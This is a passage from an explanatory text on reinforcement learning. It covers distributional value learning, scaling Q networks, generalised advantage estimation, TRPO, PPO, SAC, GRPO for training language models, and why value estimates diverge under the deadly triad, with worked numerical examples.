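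Double Q-learning corrects value estimates that are too high. Hessel and colleagues suspect that it added little to Rainbow because Rainbow's distribution covered only returns from −10 to 10. Actual returns were often higher, so the estimates were already too low. An ablation therefore measures how much a component adds to one particular combination of components.

### From squared error to classification

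An ordinary Q network estimates only the expected return, so it outputs 1 both for a certain return of 1 and for a bet that returns 0 or 2 with equal chance. A distributional Q network estimates the probability of each return, so it can distinguish the two. In Rainbow, the network has 51 outputs per action, one for each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. A softmax turns these outputs into probabilities, and the Q value is the average of the returns weighted by those probabilities.

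To build a target, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every return in it by γ and adds the reward. The results fall between the fixed points, which are 0.4 apart, so the algorithm splits the probability of each result between the two nearest points. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a return of 2 becomes 2.98, and 55% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and predicted distributions, the standard loss for classification.

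The method changes both what the network predicts and the loss that trains it. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) separated these changes. They kept DQN's ordinary target, a single number, and turned it into a histogram by centring a narrow bell curve on it and measuring how much of the curve falls into each bin. This method, HL-Gauss, spreads a target over about six neighbouring bins, and the histogram contains no information about how returns vary.

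On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss did better than both squared error and C51, the distributional method that Rainbow adapted. A control with the same softmax output but a squared-error loss gained nothing, so most of the benefit seems to come from the cross-entropy loss. Putting the target's probability on only the two nearest bins did worse than squared error in the same test, so spreading it over more bins matters too.

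The gains also appeared outside single Atari games. A 60-million-parameter transformer trained on recorded data from a simulated robot arm reached 67% higher peak performance with HL-Gauss. The reported improvement at chess was 70%, but there the network copied the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish and did not bootstrap. The chess comparison was also with a simpler classification target, so it does not show how squared error would have done.

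One reason for the gains is that cross-entropy bounds the gradient on each logit. That gradient is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The squared-error gradient grows in proportion to the error, so one wildly wrong target can dominate a batch. Farebrother and colleagues also found evidence that the gains depend on noise. When they added random noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. When they removed the randomness from the Atari games, the two performed about equally.

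### Why larger networks made things worse

Q networks have often done worse as they grew, whereas larger networks usually do better in supervised learning. In *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), enlarging a transformer that predicts Q values cut its success rate from 46% to 6% in one case. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to overfitting, unstable optimisation and plasticity loss, which is a declining ability to fit new targets. Each of these can do harm because a Q network trains on its own predictions. A larger network can fit the errors in its targets more closely, and those errors then feed into the next targets.

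Several changes now let larger Q networks perform better. One is normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. If layer normalisation comes just before the last layer, the vector entering that layer has a fixed length, so the predicted value cannot exceed that length times the length of the layer's weight vector. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that on a simulated peg-insertion task, a Q network without normalisation failed almost entirely. Either of two kinds of normalisation fixed this, with little difference between them.

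The choice of loss also affects how well a Q network learns. *Momba* (2026) compared a plain network with SimBa, an architecture that includes normalisation, on tasks with several rewards at once. The plain network performed poorly at every size when trained with squared error, but with a categorical loss it matched or beat SimBa trained with squared error. So normalisation and a categorical loss seem to solve partly the same problem.

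Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, combined a normalised network with cross-entropy training in a method called BRC. The network has residual connections, which let each block of layers add a correction to its input. A learned vector indicates the current task, so one network can learn many. They scaled the network to a billion parameters, about 600 times the size of DQN, and trained it on its own experience, without demonstrations. Plain networks got worse as they grew, even with data from many tasks, while BRC kept improving.

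On a benchmark of 20 humanoid robot tasks, the multi-task network needed about half as much experience as separate networks for each task. In the larger networks, gradients from different tasks also pointed in opposite directions less often. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of their three changes on a smaller set of humanoid tasks. They attribute about 60% of the improvement to the larger, normalised network and the rest to the loss and the task vector.

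Transformers needed a different fix. Dong and colleagues found that as they made their transformer Q network larger, its attention (the weights that determine how much each input counts) concentrated on a few inputs. They added a loss term that keeps the attention spread out. On 25 simulated manipulation tasks learned from fixed datasets, their largest network then did up to 43% better than their smallest, while earlier methods got worse as their networks grew.

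Deeper networks can also help. Dong and colleagues cite 2025 work in which much deeper networks improved self-supervised contrastive reinforcement learning. This method trains the value network to identify which states actually followed an action, a classification problem with no bootstrapped target.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning* instead restricts what a large network can learn, by training only a small correction to each weight matrix. It reports lower loss and better performance, so larger networks seem to help only when something limits how freely they can fit their targets. Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots and Atari games, and the studies differ in tasks, algorithms and network sizes, so they do not establish a single best approach.

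### Actions that form a continuum

To compute each target, DQN has to find the maximum of Q over all actions. This is easy when the network has 18 outputs but hard when the actions are a robot's torques, which vary continuously. Even with only three settings per torque, a humanoid with 60 controls, the most in any of Nauman and colleagues' tasks, has 3⁶⁰ possible actions, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

The network can instead take the action as an input and output a single value. Each pass then evaluates only one action, so finding the best action requires searching a function that may have many peaks. The algorithm would have to run that search for every transition in every batch, and again each time the robot moves. The search also tends to find actions whose values the network overestimates.

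Like most researchers working on continuous control, Dong and colleagues avoid the search by training a second network to output an action with a high Q value. The Q network's derivative with respect to the action gives the direction in which to adjust that output. The second network is a policy, so the method needs both a policy and a value estimate.

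## Actor-critic methods and limits on the size of each update

Actor-critic methods train a policy network, called the actor, which chooses actions, together with a value network, called the critic, which estimates the return. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated. REINFORCE can also use a learned value function as its baseline, but in an actor-critic method the critic's estimates can also replace rewards that the agent has not collected yet.

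### Generalised advantage estimation

The actor needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Count steps from the action in question, so that it takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and earns r₁. The simplest estimate is the critic's TD error:

δ₀ = r₁ + γ V(s₁) − V(s₀)

The first two terms estimate Q and the third subtracts V. If the critic is exact, the average of δ₀ equals the advantage. Errors in the critic bias the estimate, and collecting more data does not remove that bias.

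The other extreme is the observed return minus V(s₀). V is only a baseline in this estimate, so an inaccurate critic adds no bias to the gradient. But the estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later action and reward.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blended the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

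Â = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

δ₁ is the TD error one step later, and so on. With λ = 0, only the first term remains. With λ = 1, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the observed return minus V(s₀).

In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, suppose the critic has had little training and estimates 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The agent goes right three times and earns the reward of 1. The TD errors are 0, 0.45 and 0.5. With λ = 0, the first move gets an advantage of 0, although it started a successful episode. It gets 0.81, the full return from A, with λ = 1, and 0.75 with λ = 0.95.

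A low λ gives less noise and more bias. More samples average out noise, but bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Lowering the discount factor γ also reduces noise and adds bias. But when the aim is the undiscounted return, γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, while λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. This probably explains why the best λ in the experiments was lower than the best γ. The best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99 on a pole-balancing task and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a simulated two-legged robot. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and poor performance.

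The order of the actor and critic updates matters. If the critic trained first and fitted the new batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the actor would learn nothing. Updating the actor first, using the old critic, avoids this.

### Why old data limit the step

Collecting a batch takes simulator or robot time, so it would be useful to take many gradient steps on each one. But the first step changes the policy, while the batch still contains the old policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited.

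It is easy to correct for the difference in how often the old and new policies take each action. Each sample is weighted by the importance ratio ρ, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 20% of the time, ρ is 2 and each sample of that action counts double. The average of ρÂ over the batch, where Â is the estimated advantage, is called the surrogate objective. It doesn't correct for differences in how often the two policies visit each state.

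The two-state task of Nota and Thomas illustrates the problem. The good action in the first state leads to the second state, where the good action gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is therefore the product of the probabilities of choosing the good action in each state. The old policy chooses each good action half the time, so its expected return is 0.25.

Suppose an update raises the first probability to 0.9 and, because the states share parameters, lowers the second to 0.2. Using the old policy's advantages, the change gains 0.2 in the first state and loses 0.3 in the second. The surrogate gives the loss half weight, because the old policy reached the second state half the time, so it predicts that the return will rise from 0.25 to 0.30. But the new policy reaches the second state 90% of the time, so the return actually falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

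With a step a tenth as long in the same direction, the probabilities become 0.54 and 0.47. The surrogate is 0.255 and the actual return is 0.254, so both now rise. The predicted gain is ten times smaller, but the error is a hundred times smaller because the error is the product of the two changes in probability.

### TRPO: a limit on the change in the policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general bound. They measured the change in the policy with the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

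KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Their theorem is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL in any state), with C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)²

Here L is the surrogate's prediction of the new policy's return and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. One proof pairs the two policies so that they almost always choose the same action. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first time they differ, so its error comes only from episodes in which they differ at least twice. If they differ with probability α at each step, the error is proportional to α². An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse if the advantages are exact.

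The penalty is too severe to use. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 57% gives a KL of about 0.01 and so a penalty of almost 400, while the surrogate can increase by at most 100. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL, averaged over the states in the batch, below a limit δ. The experiments used δ = 0.01.

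A fixed limit on the KL divergence allows parameter changes of different sizes, depending on the current policy. A limit of 0.01 lets an action's probability rise from 50% to 57%, or from 1% to about 3%. The second change needs a move in the logits about four times as large, so TRPO takes larger parameter steps where the policy is nearly deterministic. The natural policy gradient updates in the same direction as TRPO but uses a fixed step coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit. On simulated hopping and walking robots, the natural gradient never produced a gait that moved forward, even with a tuned step size, whereas TRPO learned both tasks.

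TRPO takes steps large enough to be practical, but it loses the guarantee because it constrains the average KL instead of the largest and uses estimated advantages. Schulman and colleagues found that constraining the average did no harm on pole balancing, the only task where they could compute the largest KL. The bound is still in use. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it for language models and notes that it also holds with the two policies swapped in the KL.

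### PPO: clipping the objective

TRPO needs an approximate second-order calculation for every update, and it does not work with networks in which the actor and critic share parameters. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, replaces the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined it for each sample as

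min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Here ε, typically 0.2, is the distance from 1 to either end of the range, and it has nothing to do with ε-greedy exploration. With ε = 0.2, there are four cases outside the range:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
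| +2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | Raises the ratio |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | Lowers the ratio |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

In the first row, the action was good and the update has already made it 50% more likely. The objective is flat at 2.4, so this sample contributes no gradient to increase the ratio further. In the third row, the action was bad but has become more likely. Clipping alone would make the objective flat there too, at −2.4, and the sample would not correct the mistake. The minimum selects −3 instead, and its gradient still lowers the ratio. Taking the minimum therefore preserves the gradient that corrects a change in the wrong direction, however large the change.

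At the start of each update, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step follows the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping has an effect only from the second step on. It does not keep ratios inside the range, because gradients from other samples can still change the shared parameters.

PPO then works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps.
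2. Compute advantages with generalised advantage estimation.
3. Make several passes over the batch in small random pieces, raising the clipped objective and training the critic. An entropy bonus is optional.
4. Discard the batch.

Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit on the size of each update, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a collapse on one task. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, while the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Having some limit therefore mattered far more than which limit was used, and the ranking among them depends on tuning. PPO learned faster than ACER, an actor-critic method with replay, on 30 of 49 Atari games, but ACER had the better final score on 28.

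### Soft actor-critic: the off-policy branch

PPO discards each batch after a few passes, which is expensive on a physical robot. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, keeps its transitions in a replay buffer, as DQN does, and handles continuous actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, train it to maximise the reward plus an entropy bonus at every step:

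Σ ( r + τ × entropy of the policy in the current state )

The entropy measures how random the policy is, and the temperature τ sets how much weight it gets relative to reward. The entropy bonus is part of the return rather than applying only to the current state, so the agent also values reaching states where it will have several good actions to choose from.

The critic is a Q network that takes the state and the action as inputs. For a stored transition (s, a, r, s′), its target is

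r + γ ( Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′ | s′) )

The current actor samples the next action a′ instead of taking it from the buffer. Old data remain valid because a stored transition records how the environment responded to an action, which does not depend on the policy. Slowly updated copies of the critic compute the targets. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

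The actor is trained by backpropagating from the critic's output, Q, through the action into the actor's parameters. The policy is Gaussian, and computing its action as the mean μ plus the standard deviation σ times a random number makes this possible. The slope of Q with respect to the action gives the direction of improvement directly, whereas REINFORCE has to try actions and compare their returns. Errors in the critic's slope therefore carry over into the actor's updates.

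Suppose the critic's estimate is Q = −(a − 1)², which peaks at a = 1. The actor moves its mean to 1. Without the entropy bonus, its standard deviation σ would shrink to 0. With the bonus, the best σ is √(τ/2), which is 0.5 for a temperature τ of 0.5 and 0.1 for τ = 0.02. The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, which changes between tasks and during training, so SAC adjusts τ automatically to keep the average entropy near a set level.

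In simulated tests, SAC did about as well as other methods on easy tasks and much better on hard ones, such as controlling a humanoid with 21 controls. It also trained a real four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 control steps, or about two hours, without simulation. The robot trained only on flat ground but could also handle a slope, a pile of wooden blocks and stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit this to the entropy bonus, although they did not test the same robot without one.

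### A language model as a policy

A language model is already a softmax policy that picks one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. An episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually 0 until the answer ends, when the model receives a single score.

This policy starts from weights pretrained on large amounts of text, whereas an Atari agent starts from random weights. The pretrained policy can already produce plausible answers, some of them correct, so it gets some reward from the beginning of training.

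The score can come from a learned reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. It can also be verifiable, meaning a program computes it. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it runs tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The program checks only the result, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning also scores 1.

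PPO works on language models, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training requires much more memory and computation. The critic is also hard to train because it has to estimate a value at every token from a score that comes only at the end of the response.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which drops the critic. For each prompt:

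1. The current policy writes a group of G answers.
2. The reward model or program scores each one.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an answer gets that same advantage.
5. The policy takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is an earlier version of the policy.

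Suppose a group has four answers and only one is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

A baseline must not depend on the action, but the group's mean does, because it includes the answer's own score. This is harmless because it has the same effect as a slightly smaller step size. Comparing each answer only with the other three would give 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct answer and 0 − ⅓ = −⅓ for a wrong one, and subtracting the group mean gives exactly ¾ of each value.

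Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when answers are scored right or wrong, the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's scores times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

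| Correct answers out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards gives more relative weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, so training optimizes the unweighted success rate.

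If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. For a question the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in 81% of groups of four. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted this way. Another variant, DAPO, discards such groups. The version in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also drops the KL penalty and sets different clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability.

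Without a critic, training assigns credit coarsely. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that when all tokens in an answer share one advantage, it is very hard to tell which ones earned it. If an answer takes a wrong step and later recovers, training reinforces the wrong step as much as the one that fixed it. A good critic could distinguish the two, because its value estimate would fall after the wrong step and rise after the fix.

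### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

The best-known result of this method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model with no training on worked examples. The reward came from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer as the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although the rules did not directly reward this.

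R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added three things when training the final model, R1: training on readable examples, a reward for staying in one language, and a later stage with learned reward models for general requests. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, far above PPO's usual 0.2. This allows probability ratios from −9 to 11. Because a ratio cannot be negative, clipping never affects wrong answers, and it affects correct ones only when a token has become more than 11 times as likely. According to DeepSeek, a lower value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. With so wide a range, a small learning rate, a single pass over each batch and a weak KL penalty have to do most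 of the limiting of each update.

Later systems still compare answers within a group but limit updates differently. Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model described in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), was trained with verifiable rewards, eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Another source of instability was that the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Ring-1T's variant of GRPO ignores tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much.

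In 2026, Bay and Yearick called GRPO the "workhorse" of training with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, where the group consists of whole attempts at a task, including calls to external tools. *APPO* (2026) lists several closely related methods, including CISPO, which clips the importance weights themselves, and REINFORCE++, which adds PPO's refinements to REINFORCE without a critic. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clipping. This evidence comes from research papers and openly documented models, so it may not describe how companies train the strongest closed models.

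The five main algorithms so far differ in what they learn, which data they can use and how they restrain each update:

| Algorithm | What is learned | Data | What limits the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | A policy, often with a baseline | Episodes from the current policy, used once | Only the step size |
| DQN | A Q network, from which the policy follows | Replay buffer | Nothing limits the policy; a frozen target network slows changes in the targets |
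| PPO | A policy and a value network | A new batch from the current policy, used for several passes | Clipping of the importance ratio |
| SAC | A policy and two Q networks | Replay buffer | No direct limit; the entropy bonus keeps the policy random and the targets change slowly |
| GRPO | A policy only | New groups of answers to each prompt | Clipping, often with a KL penalty towards a reference model |

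## When value estimates diverge

DQN and SAC both train a Q network on replayed data, towards targets computed partly from the network's own estimates. These estimates usually settle, but they can diverge, meaning they grow without limit. In the one-parameter chain, ten updates on a single transition pushed an estimate to 2.2, although no return in that task exceeds 1, and further updates would have kept raising it. Overestimation is a separate failure, a bias from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, though the two often occur together.

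Value estimates can diverge when training combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". DQN uses all three.

### Two states and one parameter

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain divergence with an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. State s₁ leads to state s₂, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The estimated values are w for s₁ and 2w for s₂, where w is a single parameter. Both estimates are correct when w is 0.

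Suppose training updates only s₁. Its target is γ × 2w, and the usual step is

w ← w + α (2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1)) w

When γ is above 0.5, each update multiplies w by more than 1. Josiah Hanna uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. With these values, the multiplier is 1.098, and 100 updates make w more than 11,000 times larger. If w starts at 1, the estimate for s₁ is 1 and its target is 1.98. One update raises the estimate by 0.098 and the target by 0.194, so the error grows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the correct solution in a similar example as a repelling equilibrium. Here, an estimate that starts at exactly 0, the correct value, stays there, and any other moves away.

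Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, 0, and each update shrinks w by 10%. With a table, the estimate for s₁ moves to 0.99 times the estimate for s₂ and stops there. The estimate for s₁ may be wrong, since s₂ never gets an update, but it does not keep growing.

Suppose that s₂ leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. On-policy data then contains an average of ten steps in s₂ for each step in s₁. An update to s₁ raises w by 0.98αw and an update to s₂ lowers it by 0.436αw, so w falls overall. If training instead updates the two states equally often, the increases are larger than the decreases and w diverges.

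### What holds for each pair

The common summary that any two of the three are safe together holds for linear approximators but not always for neural networks.

*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) proved that, for a fixed policy and a linear approximator, bootstrapped value estimates trained on on-policy data converge with probability 1, and it bounded the remaining error. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) showed that convergence is guaranteed if states are sampled as often as the policy visits them, but that the estimates can diverge if the sampling frequencies are unrelated to the policy. This guarantee does not extend to non-linear approximators. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) cites a counterexample, also by Tsitsiklis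 and Van Roy, in which a non-linear approximator diverges on on-policy data.

Bootstrapping from off-policy data converges when the values are stored in a table, under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. Function approximation with off-policy data but no bootstrapping is ordinary regression, because the targets are observed returns that do not change with the parameters. A linear approximator then reaches the best fit, while a neural network can settle in a local optimum, as it can in supervised learning. However, the reweighted returns can be very noisy. Suppose the policy being evaluated always picks the same one of two actions, but the data came from choosing between them at random with equal probability. On average, only one ten-step episode in 1,024 matches the policy at every step, and the importance ratios multiply its return by 1,024 and all other returns by zero.

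### A frozen copy and an extra parameter

A target network slows the growth in the two-state example but does not stop it. If the target network's copy of w stayed fixed at w⁻, w would approach 1.98w⁻ and stop growing. When w is copied every ten updates, 100 updates multiply it by about 140, compared with more than 11,000 without a target network. When w is copied every 100 updates, it roughly doubles between copies, so after 1,000 updates it is more than 900 times its starting value.

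Adding one more learnable parameter, u, stops the divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the estimates for s₁ and s₂ to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updated both states equally often. The values rose sharply at first, then returned to 0. With u fixed at 0, the estimate for s₂ is always twice that for s₁, so the target for s₁ is always too high. As u grows, the ratio between the two estimates falls towards 1. The updates to s₁ then raise the values less, until the updates to s₂, which always lower them, have the larger effect.

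Value estimates can also diverge when the approximator has enough capacity. A second classic example, by Leemon Baird, has seven states and again only zero rewards. One action leads to state 7 and the other to one of the remaining six at random. The policy under evaluation always goes to state 7, while the data cover all seven states about equally. Each state has its own parameter, and all seven share another, which counts once in the estimates for the first six states and twice in the estimate for state 7. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) notes that the features are linearly independent, so this approximator can represent any set of values, as a table could. Ordinary Q-learning still diverges because updates to the first six states keep raising the shared parameter.

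### How often it happens on Atari

These examples are tiny and contrived, and DQN learned dozens of games with all three ingredients. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of about 20 million frames for each combination. The variants differed in four respects:

- how they computed the bootstrap target (four ways)
- how many steps of reward they added up before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10)
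- how strongly replay favoured transitions with large errors, with or without a correction by importance ratios (seven settings)
- the size of the network (four sizes)

Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. The team called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence, and it occurred in 61% of plain Q-learning runs. No run produced an infinite or undefined number. Estimates often passed a million and then came back below 100, much like the two-state example with the extra parameter.

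Runs were most stable when the frozen copy evaluated the next action, as in DQN and double Q-learning. Inverse double Q-learning used the copy only to pick the next action and evaluated it with the network in training. This reduces overestimation but still bootstraps on a network that keeps changing, and 33% of these runs soft-diverged.

Bootstrapping after more steps also made soft divergence less common. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step and in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten. Sampling transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

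Plain Q-learning soft-diverged more often with larger networks, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones. The team had expected the opposite, because larger networks can keep states apart and so behave more like a table. Double Q-learning soft-diverged in near 10% of runs at every size. The larger networks still scored higher.

Settings with unrealistic values generally played worse, but this is a correlation. Some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with values around 1,000, which is possible because an agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. The best setting was plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. The runs lasted only a tenth of the usual 200 million frames, so they provide little evidence about late training.

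### Other sources of rising and unstable values

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a milder loop called a self-reinforcing trap. In a network with one output per action, raising the value of an action in one state also raises it in similar states. After a positive reward r, the same action therefore tends to have the highest value in the next state too, so the target contains the estimate the update has just raised. If the two estimates rise together, they approach r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, the threshold for soft divergence. The trap alone can therefore make values far too high, but they can exceed 100 only if the next state's estimate rises faster than the one being trained, as in the two-state example.

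The evidence comes from the game Alien, where the best next action matched the action just taken far more often than chance would predict with 18 actions. This is consistent with the trap, but it could also be because the best action in many games stays the same for several frames.

Chen and colleagues describe two more mechanisms. When the best two actions have nearly equal values, random errors in the estimates can flip the choice between them, which changes the data the agent collects. When an algorithm reuses its data heavily, a few parameters can grow much larger than the rest, a pattern the researchers link to plasticity loss. Their algorithm counters all three mechanisms. It did well on Atari with only 100,000 steps of experience and on Procgen, a set of randomly generated games, and training was more stable.

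### Gradient TD methods

The usual update treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same parameters, so the update is not the gradient of any loss. In the two-state example, the squared TD error for s₁ is (0.98w)², and descending its full gradient would shrink w.

This is harder with random transitions because the full gradient contains a product of two averages over the next state, and a single sampled transition gives a biased estimate of that product. Gradient TD methods estimate one of the averages with a second set of parameters, updated on a faster schedule. According to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original method, GTD, is slow, while a later one, TDC, converges and is nearly as fast as ordinary TD learning. The paper extends TDC's convergence proof to eligibility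 traces, which spread each update over recently visited states.

Few people use gradient temporal-difference methods in deep reinforcement learning. Fellows and colleagues attribute this to the second step size, which is hard to tune, and to the noise that the second set of parameters can add. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tested control versions with neural networks. The plain version, QC, learned very slowly. QRC, which adds a penalty on the second set of parameters, was stable and insensitive to the step size. Ordinary Q-learning also did well on the same tasks, but adding a target network made it perform worse.

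### Target networks with a penalty

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a slowly moving target network with a ridge penalty, which adds η times the squared size of the weights to the loss. They proved that with this combination, linear Q-learning converges when trained on off-policy data, even if the policy that collects the data keeps changing. The proof also requires features of limited size and two operations that cap the length of the parameter vectors.

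The drawback of the penalty is that it pulls estimates towards zero. In the two-state example with updates to s₁ only, η has to exceed 0.98 before the frozen copy stops growing. This does no harm there, because the correct value is 0, but a penalty that strong would cut a correct estimate of 1 to about a half. On Baird's example, the target network prevented divergence without any penalty, while standard methods with a mild penalty and no target network still diverged.

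Fellows and colleagues explain when a frozen copy is enough to make training converge. Fitting each frozen target completely must bring the estimates closer to the solution, and there must be enough updates between copies. Baird's approximator meets the first condition because it can fit every state separately. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, it diverged when the copy was refreshed every 5 or 10 updates and converged when it was refreshed every 500. The two-state example does not meet the first condition, since each full fit multiplies w by 1.98. The step size also must not shrink to zero, or w will hardly move between copies and training will behave as if there were no copy.

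They also propose penalties that vanish when the network equals its frozen copy, which leaves the solution unchanged, and they prove that some penalty strength always passes the test. But these penalties cannot fix the two-state example. They do not remove the net upward pressure of 2γ − 1, so if fitting a frozen target settles at all, it settles above the frozen value.

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* that a target network acts as an implicit, inflexible penalty. They replaced it with an explicit penalty on the network's outputs and got better performance from the same amount of experience.

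### Penalties that make things worse

In supervised learning, a stronger penalty on the weights reliably shrinks them. Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, showed that bootstrapping breaks this rule. With one parameter, the penalised solution is

w = b / (A + η)

where b depends on the rewards and A on the features and the mix of data. On-policy, A is positive, so a larger η means a smaller w. Off-policy, A can be negative. It is −0.98 in the two-state example, so if that example had a reward, a penalty near 0.98 would make the denominator almost zero and the solution enormous.

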